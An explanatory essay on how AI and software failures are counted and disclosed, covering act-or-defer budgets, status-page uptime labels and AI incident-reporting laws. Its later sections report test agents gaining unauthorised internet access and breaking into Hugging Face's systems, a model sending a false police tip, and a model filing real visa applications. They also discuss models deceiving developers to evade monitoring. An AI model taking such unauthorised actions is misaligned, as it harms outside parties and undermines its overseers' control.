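*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) shows that how a company sets these separate budgets matters as much as having them. In the study, three language models debated multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. After each round, software used earlier questions on which the debate had gone similarly to calculate a cautious lower estimate of the chance that the current answer was right. The system acted on the answer if the estimate was high enough, and deferred to a person if it was still too low after the last round.

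The user sets a budget β, the largest acceptable share of all questions on which the system acts and is wrong. It has three parts:

β = δ + α + ε

Here δ covers bad luck in the statistical estimate, ε covers information lost when the software summarises the debate, and α is the remaining risk of a wrong answer. In the experiments, δ is 3% and ε is 2%, so a budget of 15% leaves 10% for α, and the system acts only when its lower estimate is at least 90%. The guarantee holds only if the estimate allows enough for differences between the earlier questions and the current one, and if the summary loses no more information than ε allows. Tests can show that one of these conditions has been violated, but they can't prove that both hold.

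On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions from eight subjects, the system acted on 71.1% of the questions and was right on 93.9% of those. In a separate analysis by subject, the results were much less even:

| Subject | Budget for wrong actions | Share acted on | Accuracy when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 29% | 77.8% | 97.0% |
| Health | 47% | 61.2% | 90.4% |
| Law | 80% | 74.3% | 73.0% |
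| Mathematics | 14% | 0% | – |

In law, the system acted wrongly on about 20% of all questions, compared with 4.4% for the pooled set. Yet no subject exceeded its budget, because each budget was about 2.4 times the models' own error rate in that subject, a multiple chosen on the pooled data. The models did worst in law, where they got roughly a third of the questions wrong. Law therefore got a budget of 80%, which the system could not have exceeded even by acting on every question, and it answered most of them. One subset of another benchmark got a budget of 119%. The models did best in mathematics, where they got only about 6% wrong, and the resulting budget was so strict that the system left every question to people.

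Pooling alone probably didn't cause the poor result in law, because accuracy ranged only from 91.5% to 96.8% when Wang and colleagues divided the acted-on answers by subject in another check. The more likely cause is the rule that allows more errors wherever the models already make more. Wang and colleagues report the weak subgroups as possible failures and suggest choosing the multiple separately for each subgroup or giving the software more information about the debate.

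A fixed budget avoids rewarding poor performance. Under a budget that allowed wrong actions on 15% of questions whatever the subject, the system acted on only 29.8% of the pooled questions but was right on 98.0% of those. Small slices remain a problem. In a similar test, cutting the number of earlier questions from 5,319 to 1,329 reduced the share of questions the system acted on from 26.8% to 0.1%. A system like this would send almost every question from a small language community to a person, which is safe only if someone is available to answer.

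### Severity classes and the example of aviation

Separate budgets for each level of severity would stop a company from offsetting more deleted databases with fewer citation errors. Aircraft certification has worked this way for decades. Under US and European guidance, a failure that seriously reduces safety margins or greatly increases the crew's work should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for failures that could seriously injure or kill a few people on board, and about once in a billion hours for catastrophic ones.

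The last figure began as a kind of budget. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gives one in 10 million. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000

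Safety engineers therefore put numbers on the risk of death, and an AI company that refuses to do so isn't necessarily being more careful. But an aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design meets these limits before the aircraft carries passengers, and a regulator checks its work. A year without accidents doesn't make a later crash acceptable. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

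The calculations would be hard to copy for language models. Aircraft engineers combine the known failure rates of individual parts and show that several would have to fail together, rather than flying a billion test hours. A language model has no separate parts with known rates of encouraging self-harm, and establishing such a low rate by testing alone would take far too many trials. The method suits the software around an agent better. If data is lost only when the agent makes a mistake, a person mistakenly approves the deletion and the backup fails, engineers can estimate each risk separately, although a hurried person may approve whatever the agent proposes.

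### No budget, and rules for single events

For some outcomes, such as permanent loss of a customer's data, a company can set the budget at zero. Engineers then have to look for the conditions that make a failure possible instead of waiting for a burn rate to rise, because even one failure exceeds the budget.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate this with a 2021 outage at Google. A program that adjusted each service's limit on computing capacity received a figure that was too low for a critical service, so it planned to cut that service's limit. The program delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but it never notified anyone. The cut did no damage during those weeks, so an error budget would have shown nothing wrong. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

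According to a USENIX article, Google now searches its system designs for hazards before they cause damage, and has found hundreds of dangerous scenarios with a few weeks of engineers' work per system. The article doesn't compare outage rates before and after, so it doesn't show how many outages the method prevents. For AI agents, the equivalent hazard is an agent that can delete a live database with no separate backup. A company can count such agents before any of them makes a mistake, and reduce the number to zero.

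An error budget of zero works poorly for responses that encourage self-harm. With a billion messages a day, a company would probably exceed it constantly, and staff would soon ignore a rule that required a freeze after every case. They might also stop looking for cases. This might explain why British construction companies with zero-accident policies had a bad safety record, though the study's result doesn't establish it.

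A rule tied to a single event can be more specific, and it applies no matter how many other conversations went well. One confirmed case of encouragement could require staff to preserve the conversation, investigate it within a day and test whether small variations produce the same answer. If they do, the company would restrict the feature or restore an earlier model. One database deletion could suspend every agent's permission to delete databases until engineers understand the cause.

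An error-budget rule needs to stop whatever is causing the failures. Freezing releases protects a website because its current version usually works and changes are the main danger. If the current AI model is encouraging self-harm, a freeze keeps it in service and may delay its replacement. Banning further updates after the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have left every ChatGPT user with that version.

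## What public status pages count as a failure

Customers rarely see a company's error budget, but they can see its status page, which lists current incidents and often gives an uptime percentage for the past 90 days. That percentage often comes from labels chosen by employees rather than from direct measurement. When something breaks, an employee opens an incident and picks a severity for each affected part of the service. Software then converts the labelled minutes into a percentage.

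GitHub, which hosts software code, once had a status page whose graphs came straight from the company's internal measurements, according to its *New Status Site* (2012).

Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components* explains how the company's status-page software, Statuspage, calculates uptime from labels:

uptime = 1 − (major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes) / total minutes

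Atlassian's status page software weights a partial outage at 30% of a major one because it affects only some users. Companies that use the software can't change this weight. "Degraded performance" and scheduled maintenance don't count as downtime. An incident that staff post affects the uptime record only if they also mark a component as being in a partial or major outage. Staff can edit the record later, for example to add an outage they forgot or to shorten one they left open by mistake. Atlassian points out that a status page with an uptime display can also serve as a sales tool.

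Like incident-ratio, this percentage depends on someone deciding that an incident has happened. It also depends on which label that person chooses.

### GitHub's three labels

In April 2026, GitHub began publishing an uptime percentage for each of its services and added a third, milder severity level:

| Label | What it means | Share of the time that counts as downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Major outage | The service is unavailable to most or all users | 100% |
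| Partial outage | A significant part is unavailable, or a "meaningful number" of users have severe problems | 30% |
| Degraded performance | The service works, but with delays, missing functions or errors in a small percentage of requests | 0% |

GitHub used to classify every incident as at least a partial outage, even when it disrupted very little. The company says this led users to believe that a service was unavailable when it still worked. That is a fair reason for a milder label, but the definitions contain no numbers. An employee has to judge whether the affected percentage is "small" or the number of users "meaningful", and that judgment determines whether an hour-long incident counts as 18 minutes of downtime or none.

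GitHub describes its calculation as industry standard, and its weights match Atlassian's. Another supplier of status-page software, incident.io, uses a stricter rule. According to its documentation, *Status Pages*, partial and complete outages both count in full as downtime, while degraded performance counts as uptime.

Suppose a service has trouble for 60 of the 2,160 hours in a 90-day period. If GitHub labels this a partial outage, the 60 hours count as 18, and uptime is 1 − 18/2,160, or 99.17%. The other combinations are:

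| Label for the 60 hours | Uptime with GitHub's weights | Uptime with incident.io's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Major outage | 97.22% | 97.22% |
| Partial outage | 99.17% | 97.22% |
| Degraded performance | 100% | 100% |

The label can matter more than the formula. Changing it from partial outage to degraded performance removes all the downtime under either rule.

The figures may also differ greatly from what users experienced. Assuming even traffic, if 10% of requests failed during the 60 hours, 0.28% of all requests in the period failed. If 60% failed during those hours, the share for the whole period was 1.67%. GitHub's figure of 0.83% would be accurate only if 30% of requests failed during those hours.

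An incident can disable a single feature completely or affect a small share of overall traffic. In its availability report for April, GitHub (2026) describes one incident in which every code search failed for two hours and 20 minutes. In another, about 40% of attempts to start an online coding environment failed. A third affected 5–7% of overall traffic. As of December 2026, code search is not among the 11 components on GitHub's status page, so the page has no separate uptime figure that would fall if every search failed.

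The length of an incident is uncertain too. The April report lists a fault in GitHub Pages, which hosts websites, as lasting 39 minutes, but gives the period of elevated errors as 97 minutes. GitHub took about 53 minutes to detect the problem. In November, a bug that kept logging people out lasted two weeks, while the notice about it was open for 71 minutes. GitHub says that its uptime figures use each incident's duration, but doesn't say whether it measures that from when the fault begins or from when staff declare an incident.

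### Moving model outages out of the Copilot figure

GitHub's April change also affected Copilot, its AI coding assistant, which offers models from several companies. When one of those models failed, GitHub used to declare an incident for Copilot as a whole. It now reports the failure under a new component called "Copilot AI Model Providers". GitHub reasons that users can choose another model or let Copilot choose one for them.

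This is sensible for someone who doesn't mind which model answers, but less so for someone who has built a workflow around a particular model. Sometimes the problem also affects more than one model. On November 19, 2026, an average of 45% of Copilot requests to the model GPT-6 Luna failed for 40 minutes, and another option, Copilot Fusion Max, was temporarily unavailable. GitHub initially labeled the incident as degraded performance at Copilot AI Model Providers. If GitHub kept that label, the incident didn't lower the uptime of Copilot or the new component.

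The new component is also an aggregate, because it covers every outside model. MAI-Code-2 had problems on November 24, November 25 and December 2, but the component's percentage did not show which model was unreliable. The written notices do name the model. GitHub (2026) had promised in February to work towards this kind of detail.

GitHub's own faults can be just as hard to find in the uptime percentages. For about two hours on November 24 and 25, a configuration change caused an average of 34.2% of requests for code suggestions to fail. The public updates described the problem clearly but didn't link it to any component. Under Atlassian's rule, the incident would have affected an uptime figure only if staff had also marked a component as having an outage.

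### How much of GitHub was down?

GitHub's status page gives no uptime figure for the platform as a whole. Marek Šuppa's unofficial "Missing GitHub Status Page" calculates one by reconstructing past incidents from archived copies of GitHub's updates. It adds up the time when any service had an incident, counting overlaps only once.

The unofficial page showed about 89% uptime over 90 days when the software developer Evan Hahn responded with *In defense of GitHub's poor uptime*, which argues that such a combined figure overstates the trouble a user meets. But The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, which quotes a reading of 85.51% from a different time, says the unofficial page is probably a better estimate than GitHub's own for heavy users. It also says the figure means part of GitHub was down for two to three hours a day, although 14.49% of a day is nearly three and a half hours.

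A simple example shows how such different figures can describe the same events. Suppose a platform has ten services. Each is in partial outage 1% of the time, and no two outages overlap. During an outage, 5% of requests to the affected service fail. With even traffic, the platform could truthfully publish any of these:

| What it measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of requests that succeed | 99.95% |
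| Uptime of each service with GitHub's weights | 99.7% |
| Uptime of each service if partial outages count in full | 99% |
| Share of time with no incident at any service | 90% |

If the outages were independent instead, some would overlap, and the last figure would be 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. If all ten services always failed together, it would be 99%.

The 90% figure is irrelevant to someone who uses only one of the services. But a developer who uploads code, asks colleagues to review it and waits for automatic tests may need three services in a row. If their incidents never overlap, at least one of the three has an incident 3% of the time. Even for someone who needs all ten, 90% underestimates the useful time, because 95% of requests succeed during each incident.

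The same reasoning helps explain the gap between GitHub's official and unofficial figures. In a Hacker News discussion, *An Update on GitHub Availability*, one commenter multiplied the official uptimes of all the services on April 28 and got 97.26%. Another called this unfair because most platforms with many services would score below 99% by this method. Multiplying assumes that the services fail independently, and the official uptimes already include GitHub's lenient weights. If all the official downtime came from partial outages, counting them in full would lower the result to about 91%, which closes about half the gap to the unofficial 85.51%. Incidents that GitHub labelled as degraded performance could explain some of the rest.

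The unofficial *GitHub SLA Tracker* provides a third estimate, with a separate figure for each service. It approximates the rule in GitHub's contracts, which counts minutes with more than 5% errors. For the first quarter of 2026, it estimates uptime of 99.74% for Git operations, which store and retrieve code, and 99.31% for the automation service Actions. Both figures are far above 85% but below the contract's target of 99.9%.

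Hahn's objection holds for most individual users, though the unofficial page correctly shows that somebody on the platform often had a problem. Neither total can show how much working time people lost. To find that out, GitHub would have to measure failures for each user, as Google did with user-uptime.

Even that measurement would miss some damage. shayon.dev's *I am not leaving GitHub any time soon* describes a fault on April 23 in which GitHub's tool for combining developers' changes silently undid earlier work in 658 code repositories. A count of failed requests can miss a merge that finishes but produces the wrong code. GitLab (2026), a rival of GitHub, acknowledges a similar limit in its contract, which counts server errors and long timeouts. A bug may make a feature unusable without causing either of those.

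### What AI companies' pages show

The status pages of AI companies have the same problem with totals. OpenAI's page listed uptimes for December 2025 to March 2026 of 99.99% for its APIs and 99.91% for ChatGPT, each covering 12 components. In a standing note on the page, OpenAI describes these figures as aggregates "across all tiers, models and error types".

The note is candid, but OpenAI doesn't explain on the page how it combines the components, and the method makes a large difference. If the API figure is weighted by traffic, a model with 1% of the traffic could be down for almost 22 hours in 90 days without the total falling below 99.99%. Under incident.io's rule for groups, the whole group counts as down whenever one of its components is down, so 99.99% would allow only 13 minutes of downtime over the same period.

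OpenAI's labels are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for ChatGPT users* (2026) labels an incident that took about an hour to resolve on January 14 as "degraded performance". OpenAI's *Users May Experience Issues Accessing ChatGPT* (2026) uses the same label for an incident on May 29 that affected 11 components, including logins and conversations. Under GitHub's weights or incident.io's rule, neither incident would reduce the calculated uptime.

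AI companies sometimes report that their models are giving worse answers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status entry from September, describes two bugs. The first affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and its impact grew from August 29. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic later added that the second bug had also affected Opus 3. It said detailed user reports had helped it find the bugs, and it later published a technical postmortem.

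Customers can use the entry to see which models to suspect and when, and recheck their work from those weeks. They can't tell how likely they were to be affected, because "a small percentage" of requests could mean one bad answer each for many customers or many bad answers for a few. The percentage also changed during the month that the phrase covers.

Other notices about quality are similarly vague:

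- IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), a copy of an Anthropic notice on an outage-tracking site, says that users of Opus 4.1 may have seen "lower intelligence" and malformed responses. The problem lasted 56 and a half hours, but the tracker lists the incident as minor and about nine hours long.
- Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI notice about reports of GPT-5.5 "performing worse for some users". OpenAI's updates ran for 32 hours, but the tracker gives the same minute for the start and the end, and leaves the duration blank.
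- IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) describes about ten hours in August when the model sometimes returned incomplete or malformed responses, or "unexpected content". The tracker lists this as minor too.

These notices concern answers that were broken or noticeably less capable, and none reports fluent but harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot began to encourage self-harm in every conversation about suicide but answered everything else well. All its requests would still succeed at the usual speed. Under GitHub's definitions, the worst label this failure would clearly qualify for is degraded performance. GitHub gives that label a weight of zero because the service "remains functional", so uptime would stay at 100%.

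Timing is another obstacle, because status pages suit faults that start suddenly and end with a repair. A model may become more flattering over several releases, with no exact start time to report. Anthropic took weeks to distinguish reports of the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 from ordinary complaints, even though those faults had start dates.

The absence of a quality notice is therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic's status page for November 3 to 17, 2026, includes entries about failed logins, delayed purchases, broken connections to other software and four minutes of overload on its newest models, but none about the models' answers. Perhaps nothing went wrong with them in those two weeks, or perhaps nobody had noticed a problem yet.

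### Why companies hesitate to post

Status pages can understate failures partly because companies may owe refunds for them. Lawrence Jones, an engineer at incident.io, describes how Slack's page reported 100% uptime for about a year up to January 2023, even though many customers had just lost service. A Slack engineer explained that the number was mainly meant to tell customers whether they would get refunds. Jones writes that when a status page is used this way, every update can cost the company money, so senior managers want to approve it first. This takes time, and customers may have worked out the problem for themselves before the notice appears.

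For customers who signed contracts before January 4, 2021, GitHub promises 99.9% uptime each quarter and refunds 10% or 25% of a service's price when it misses this target. The contract defines downtime by error rates and monitoring rather than by labels, but it refers customers to the status page for uptime figures. Customers must claim the refund in writing within 30 days of the end of the quarter. A customer who sees 100% on the page has little reason to file a claim, even if the error rate exceeded the contract's limit.

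Soon after GitHub's announcement, API Evangelist's *The Business and Politics of Platform Status Page Details* (2026) asked what the new "degraded performance" label would mean for such agreements. According to GitHub's *Updates to Customer Terms*, the company has since rewritten its contract for new customers and renewals from June 2026, and the new version largely follows Microsoft's.

Companies can also have unselfish reasons for caution. Most incidents affect only a few customers, and Jones points out that telling all of them creates work for support staff and takes up customers' time. If a company notifies a million customers and 0.1% ask for help, its support team has 1,000 extra requests to answer. If everyone spends a minute reading the notice, that adds up to almost two years. A company could avoid much of this by notifying only the affected customers, provided it can identify them,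 which is much easier with failed requests than with bad answers.

Reporting incidents openly can also hurt sales. Buyers search status pages for incidents to use in price negotiations, and competitors with worse service may report none. Jones once tried to answer a buyer's doubts by calculating each customer's exact uptime from request logs. The buyer, who knew more about contracts than software, could not follow the details and trusted the company less.

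Public comparisons add to the pressure not to report minor faults. thenines-online.vercel.app names a daily winner between Claude and OpenAI, based on each company's own status page. A service scores 100% on a day without incidents and 60% on a day with degraded performance. If both companies have the same minor fault and only one reports it, the other wins that day. IsDown's *GitHub vs GitHub Enterprise Cloud US* warns that a service may report more incidents because it is more transparent.

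Incident counts and total incident hours are also unreliable. Pingoru recorded 43 incidents for Claude.ai in June 2026 and 44 in July, but the time with at least one incident open fell from 365 hours to 63. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* shows that OpenAI had an incident open for 448 of the 744 hours in July. The unofficial GitHub page's method would put OpenAI's uptime that month at 40%, although ChatGPT worked for most people most of the time. This method also lowers a company's uptime figure when the company keeps a notice open to check that a repair has worked.

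Even accurate percentages are easy to misread. *Can We Stop With the Uptime Percentages?*, a post on Jim Nielsen's blog, points out that uptimes of 99.72% and 98.98% would both earn an A at school. Over 90 days, the first means about six hours of downtime and the second about 22.

Companies have an even stronger incentive to stay quiet about failures of behaviour than about outages. A company that hides an outage risks being caught within minutes, but customers may never notice a harmful pattern spread over thousands of separate conversations. A company that looks for such patterns and posts what it finds will also have more incidents on its record than a competitor that never looks.

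## What incident-reporting laws make public

Companies choose what to post on their status pages, but since January 2026 California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain failures to the state. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The public can read very little of what these companies report.

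### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents" and defines four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

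A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

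Only the deception category requires no actual harm. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the bill's supporters responded to opposition by narrowing some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in thousands of conversations, that would probably not be a reportable incident under SB 53, because the chatbot would not be helping with weapons or committing one of the listed crimes. For it to qualify, someone would have to argue that an ordinary conversation amounted to a "loss of control", a term the law doesn't define.

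### From discovery to the annual report

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control on January 10, 2027 and injures someone, and the developer finds out on March 10. Under California's SB 53, the developer has 15 days from the discovery, until March 25, to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law's reporting rules don't require the developer to warn the public.

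When a reporting deadline starts at discovery, a company can take months to notice a failure and still report it on time. A two-month delay before discovery is realistic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 while Anthropic was testing it. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police learned of it in early October.

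The reporting form has to ask for at least four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

SB 53 doesn't require incident reports to include how many people were affected, how long the fault lasted or what share of users encountered it, though OES could ask for more. The reports also give a single date, which suits a sudden event such as an escape better than a fault that grows over a month.

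The developer submits the report confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can use the same portal. SB 53 exempts the developer's report from public records requests. OES and the attorney general may choose to share it with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

The public gets only an annual summary. From January 1, 2027, OES must produce a report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, according to the law's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. The January 2027 injury in the example would appear in the report due on January 1, 2028, almost a year after it happened. CalMatters, a California politics news site, points out that the public won't learn which models were involved.

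The summary may also be incomplete. OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. It must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so an incident that only a user reported might never be counted in the total.

A total of 12 incidents in the summary could mean one at each of 12 companies or 12 at a single company. SB 53 doesn't require OES to distinguish these cases. It also doesn't require any figure for how much people used the models, so readers may be unable to calculate an incident rate.

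The first report under California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* had not appeared by August 2026, when the state's register of agency reports listed it as due on January 1, 2027.

### An incident below the threshold

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that Jonathan Snow of OES told a legislative hearing on August 10 the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. An OES spokesperson added that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

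That reading is plausible. Three of the four categories require injury or other actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and Mission Local mentions neither. The deception category is harder to judge, because it depends on what the test was designed to provoke and on whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mission Local doesn't report how OES answered those questions. Snow also spoke before late August, when two research groups that investigated the incident, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings.

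A threshold can hide more than an average does, because a law with a threshold counts only the incidents that individually exceed it. Suppose 100 separate cyberattacks by AI agents each cause $900 million in damage, injure nobody and involve no deception of the developer. Together they cause $90 billion in damage, but none passes the $1 billion threshold, while a single attack that causes $1.1 billion in damage does. An average would rise a little with each attack, but the count of reportable incidents stays at zero.

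In 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure, the public learned that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Reuters then linked OpenAI to an earlier incident that the company had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents either. If no other incidents qualified, the first annual report could truthfully give a total of zero, despite several break-ins that year.

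A zero could also mean that companies were not reporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gave the state no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

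The public learned about the Hugging Face incident from OpenAI and the outside investigators it let in. OpenAI limited the investigators to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity earlier, and they agreed not to examine how effectively it had responded. California's attorney general later used a separate power to get more information. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the attorney general subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation. A subpoena gives the information to the state, which may or may not publish it.

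OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the incident, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### Near misses and independent investigations

OES can't investigate every bad answer from every chatbot, so some threshold is unavoidable, but it need not depend on harm having occurred. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

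Reports of near misses can reveal a danger much sooner than reports of harm. Suppose one in 50 escapes from a test environment ends in serious harm. If the escapes are independent, a regulator that hears only about harm will receive its first report after 50 escapes on average, while one that also hears about near misses can start work after the first escape. This helps only if the near misses and the harm have the same cause.

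GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that governments make near-miss reporting mandatory and have the rules cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. With both changes, a break-in during an internal test could be reportable even if it hurt nobody.

The brief also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Independence matters because a company that invites investigators can decide which questions they may ask, as the limits on the Hugging Face investigators show. GovAI wants developers to preserve specified data, and regulators to check that fixes are made and that lessons reach the rest of the industry. Sharing these lessons could prevent a repeat, but customers would not necessarily learn what had happened.

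*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a think-tank report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable to SB 53. Singer and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" because it produces evidence about a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. They say the law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify it. ARI objects that SB 53 provides no routine verification. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also say that how incident reports are sorted is one of the early choices that will shape the law for years.

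On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended stronger AI safety rules for California. They include expanded incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development and use, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). None of these proposals is law yet, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. The proposals listed in the announcement would give the state more information, but they don't include publishing individual incident reports.

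### New York, the European Union and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call the law an important step but criticise its reach. Whether it covers a model depends partly on the computing power used to train that model, which doesn't capture what an AI agent can do once someone connects it to other software. If anyone can download a model and run it privately, its developer may never see the incidents it causes. Matias and Zhang also warn that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that no standards exist for describing an AI incident.

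SB 53 has the same weakness because it also applies only to models above a set level of computing power. It encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require them to. A threshold for who must report can therefore leave an incident unreported even when the harm is large enough to count.

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which California's SB 53 covers only in narrow circumstances.

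OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face incident to California but, according to GovAI, it did notify EU authorities. EU law gave the public no automatic right to read that notification. The EU also doesn't require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

In October 2026, the US White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and assigned an official to design the disclosure process. Days later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Two representatives and four co-sponsors had introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on July 23, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes, but it had not become law by early December.

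The federal practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Developers can report both to the three agencies.

These definitions can give very different counts of the same events. In May and August 2026, Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident under the federal definition. If the applications did no harm, they would be near misses under the definition in *Designing Incident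 Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California would count them only if they involved injury, huge damage or deception of the developer.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes reports of individual crashes involving automated vehicles. In June 2021 it ordered companies to submit these reports, and it has since posted them as downloadable spreadsheets. The order covers driverless cars and cars with advanced driver assistance, provided the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Each entry gives details such as the company, the vehicle, the month, the city and the most serious injury, and many include a short narrative.

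A reader can use this data to count the crashes with cyclists in one city or check whether one company had most of them. Outside researchers can also compare the reports with a company's own claims, as they have done with Waymo's. Readers and researchers may not be able to do any of this with SB 53's annual summary.

NHTSA also sets thresholds for reporting, which it changed in 2025. Companies must now report a crash with a driver-assistance system only if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A tow-away alone no longer requires a report. For minor crashes with driverless cars, NHTSA introduced a property-damage threshold of $1,000. It also extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five.

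The longer deadline should not affect the annual total, but the other changes can reduce it without making any car safer. Suppose companies used to file 1,000 driver-assistance reports a year and 300 of them involved only a tow. The new rule would reduce the count by 30%, even if people crashed as often as before.

An analyst with the individual reports can correct for the change by removing the tow-only crashes from the earlier years and comparing the rest. Nobody outside the agency could do this with only annual totals. Even with the individual reports, the record of less serious crashes has a gap, because companies stopped reporting some of them after the change.

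Publishing individual events leaves other gaps. The spreadsheets don't include the miles each fleet drove, so calculating a crash rate requires mileage from another source. Waymo's drives into closed freeway lanes would not appear if the cars hit nothing. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold some details as confidential business information. Tesla did this with the narratives of crashes involving its robotaxis in 2025, so readers could see that a crash had happened but not how the company described it.

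Crashes are easier to report publicly than most AI failures because they leave damage, have a time and place, and often appear in police records. A company that finds a pattern of harmful answers first has to decide whether to count it as one incident or thousands.

### The case for keeping reports confidential

In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says it wants useful information to reach "the right sets of actors" promptly. Those actors might not include the public.

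One reason to keep reports confidential is candour. A useful report explains what failed, which safeguards were inadequate and what the engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value the same information. If every report became public, lawyers might write vaguer ones, and staff might hesitate to look for problems they would then have to describe.

But even with SB 53's secrecy, a company that fears punishment has reason to be guarded in its incident reports, because the attorney general enforces the law and can pass those reports on. GovAI suggests a trial "safe harbor", which would address this fear more directly by offering legal protection to encourage early and honest reports. A developer could have this protection even if its reports were published later.

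Aviation also shows that a regulator can publish individual incidents without naming those involved. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses and other safety problems from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes identifying details and publishes many of the individual accounts in a searchable database. SB 53 requires information to be both anonymised and aggregated, although anonymising it alone would let readers see what happened in each case. Removing identifying details would work less well for AI, because readers might guess which of a few large developers had an incident, whereas they can't easily identify one pilot among thousands.

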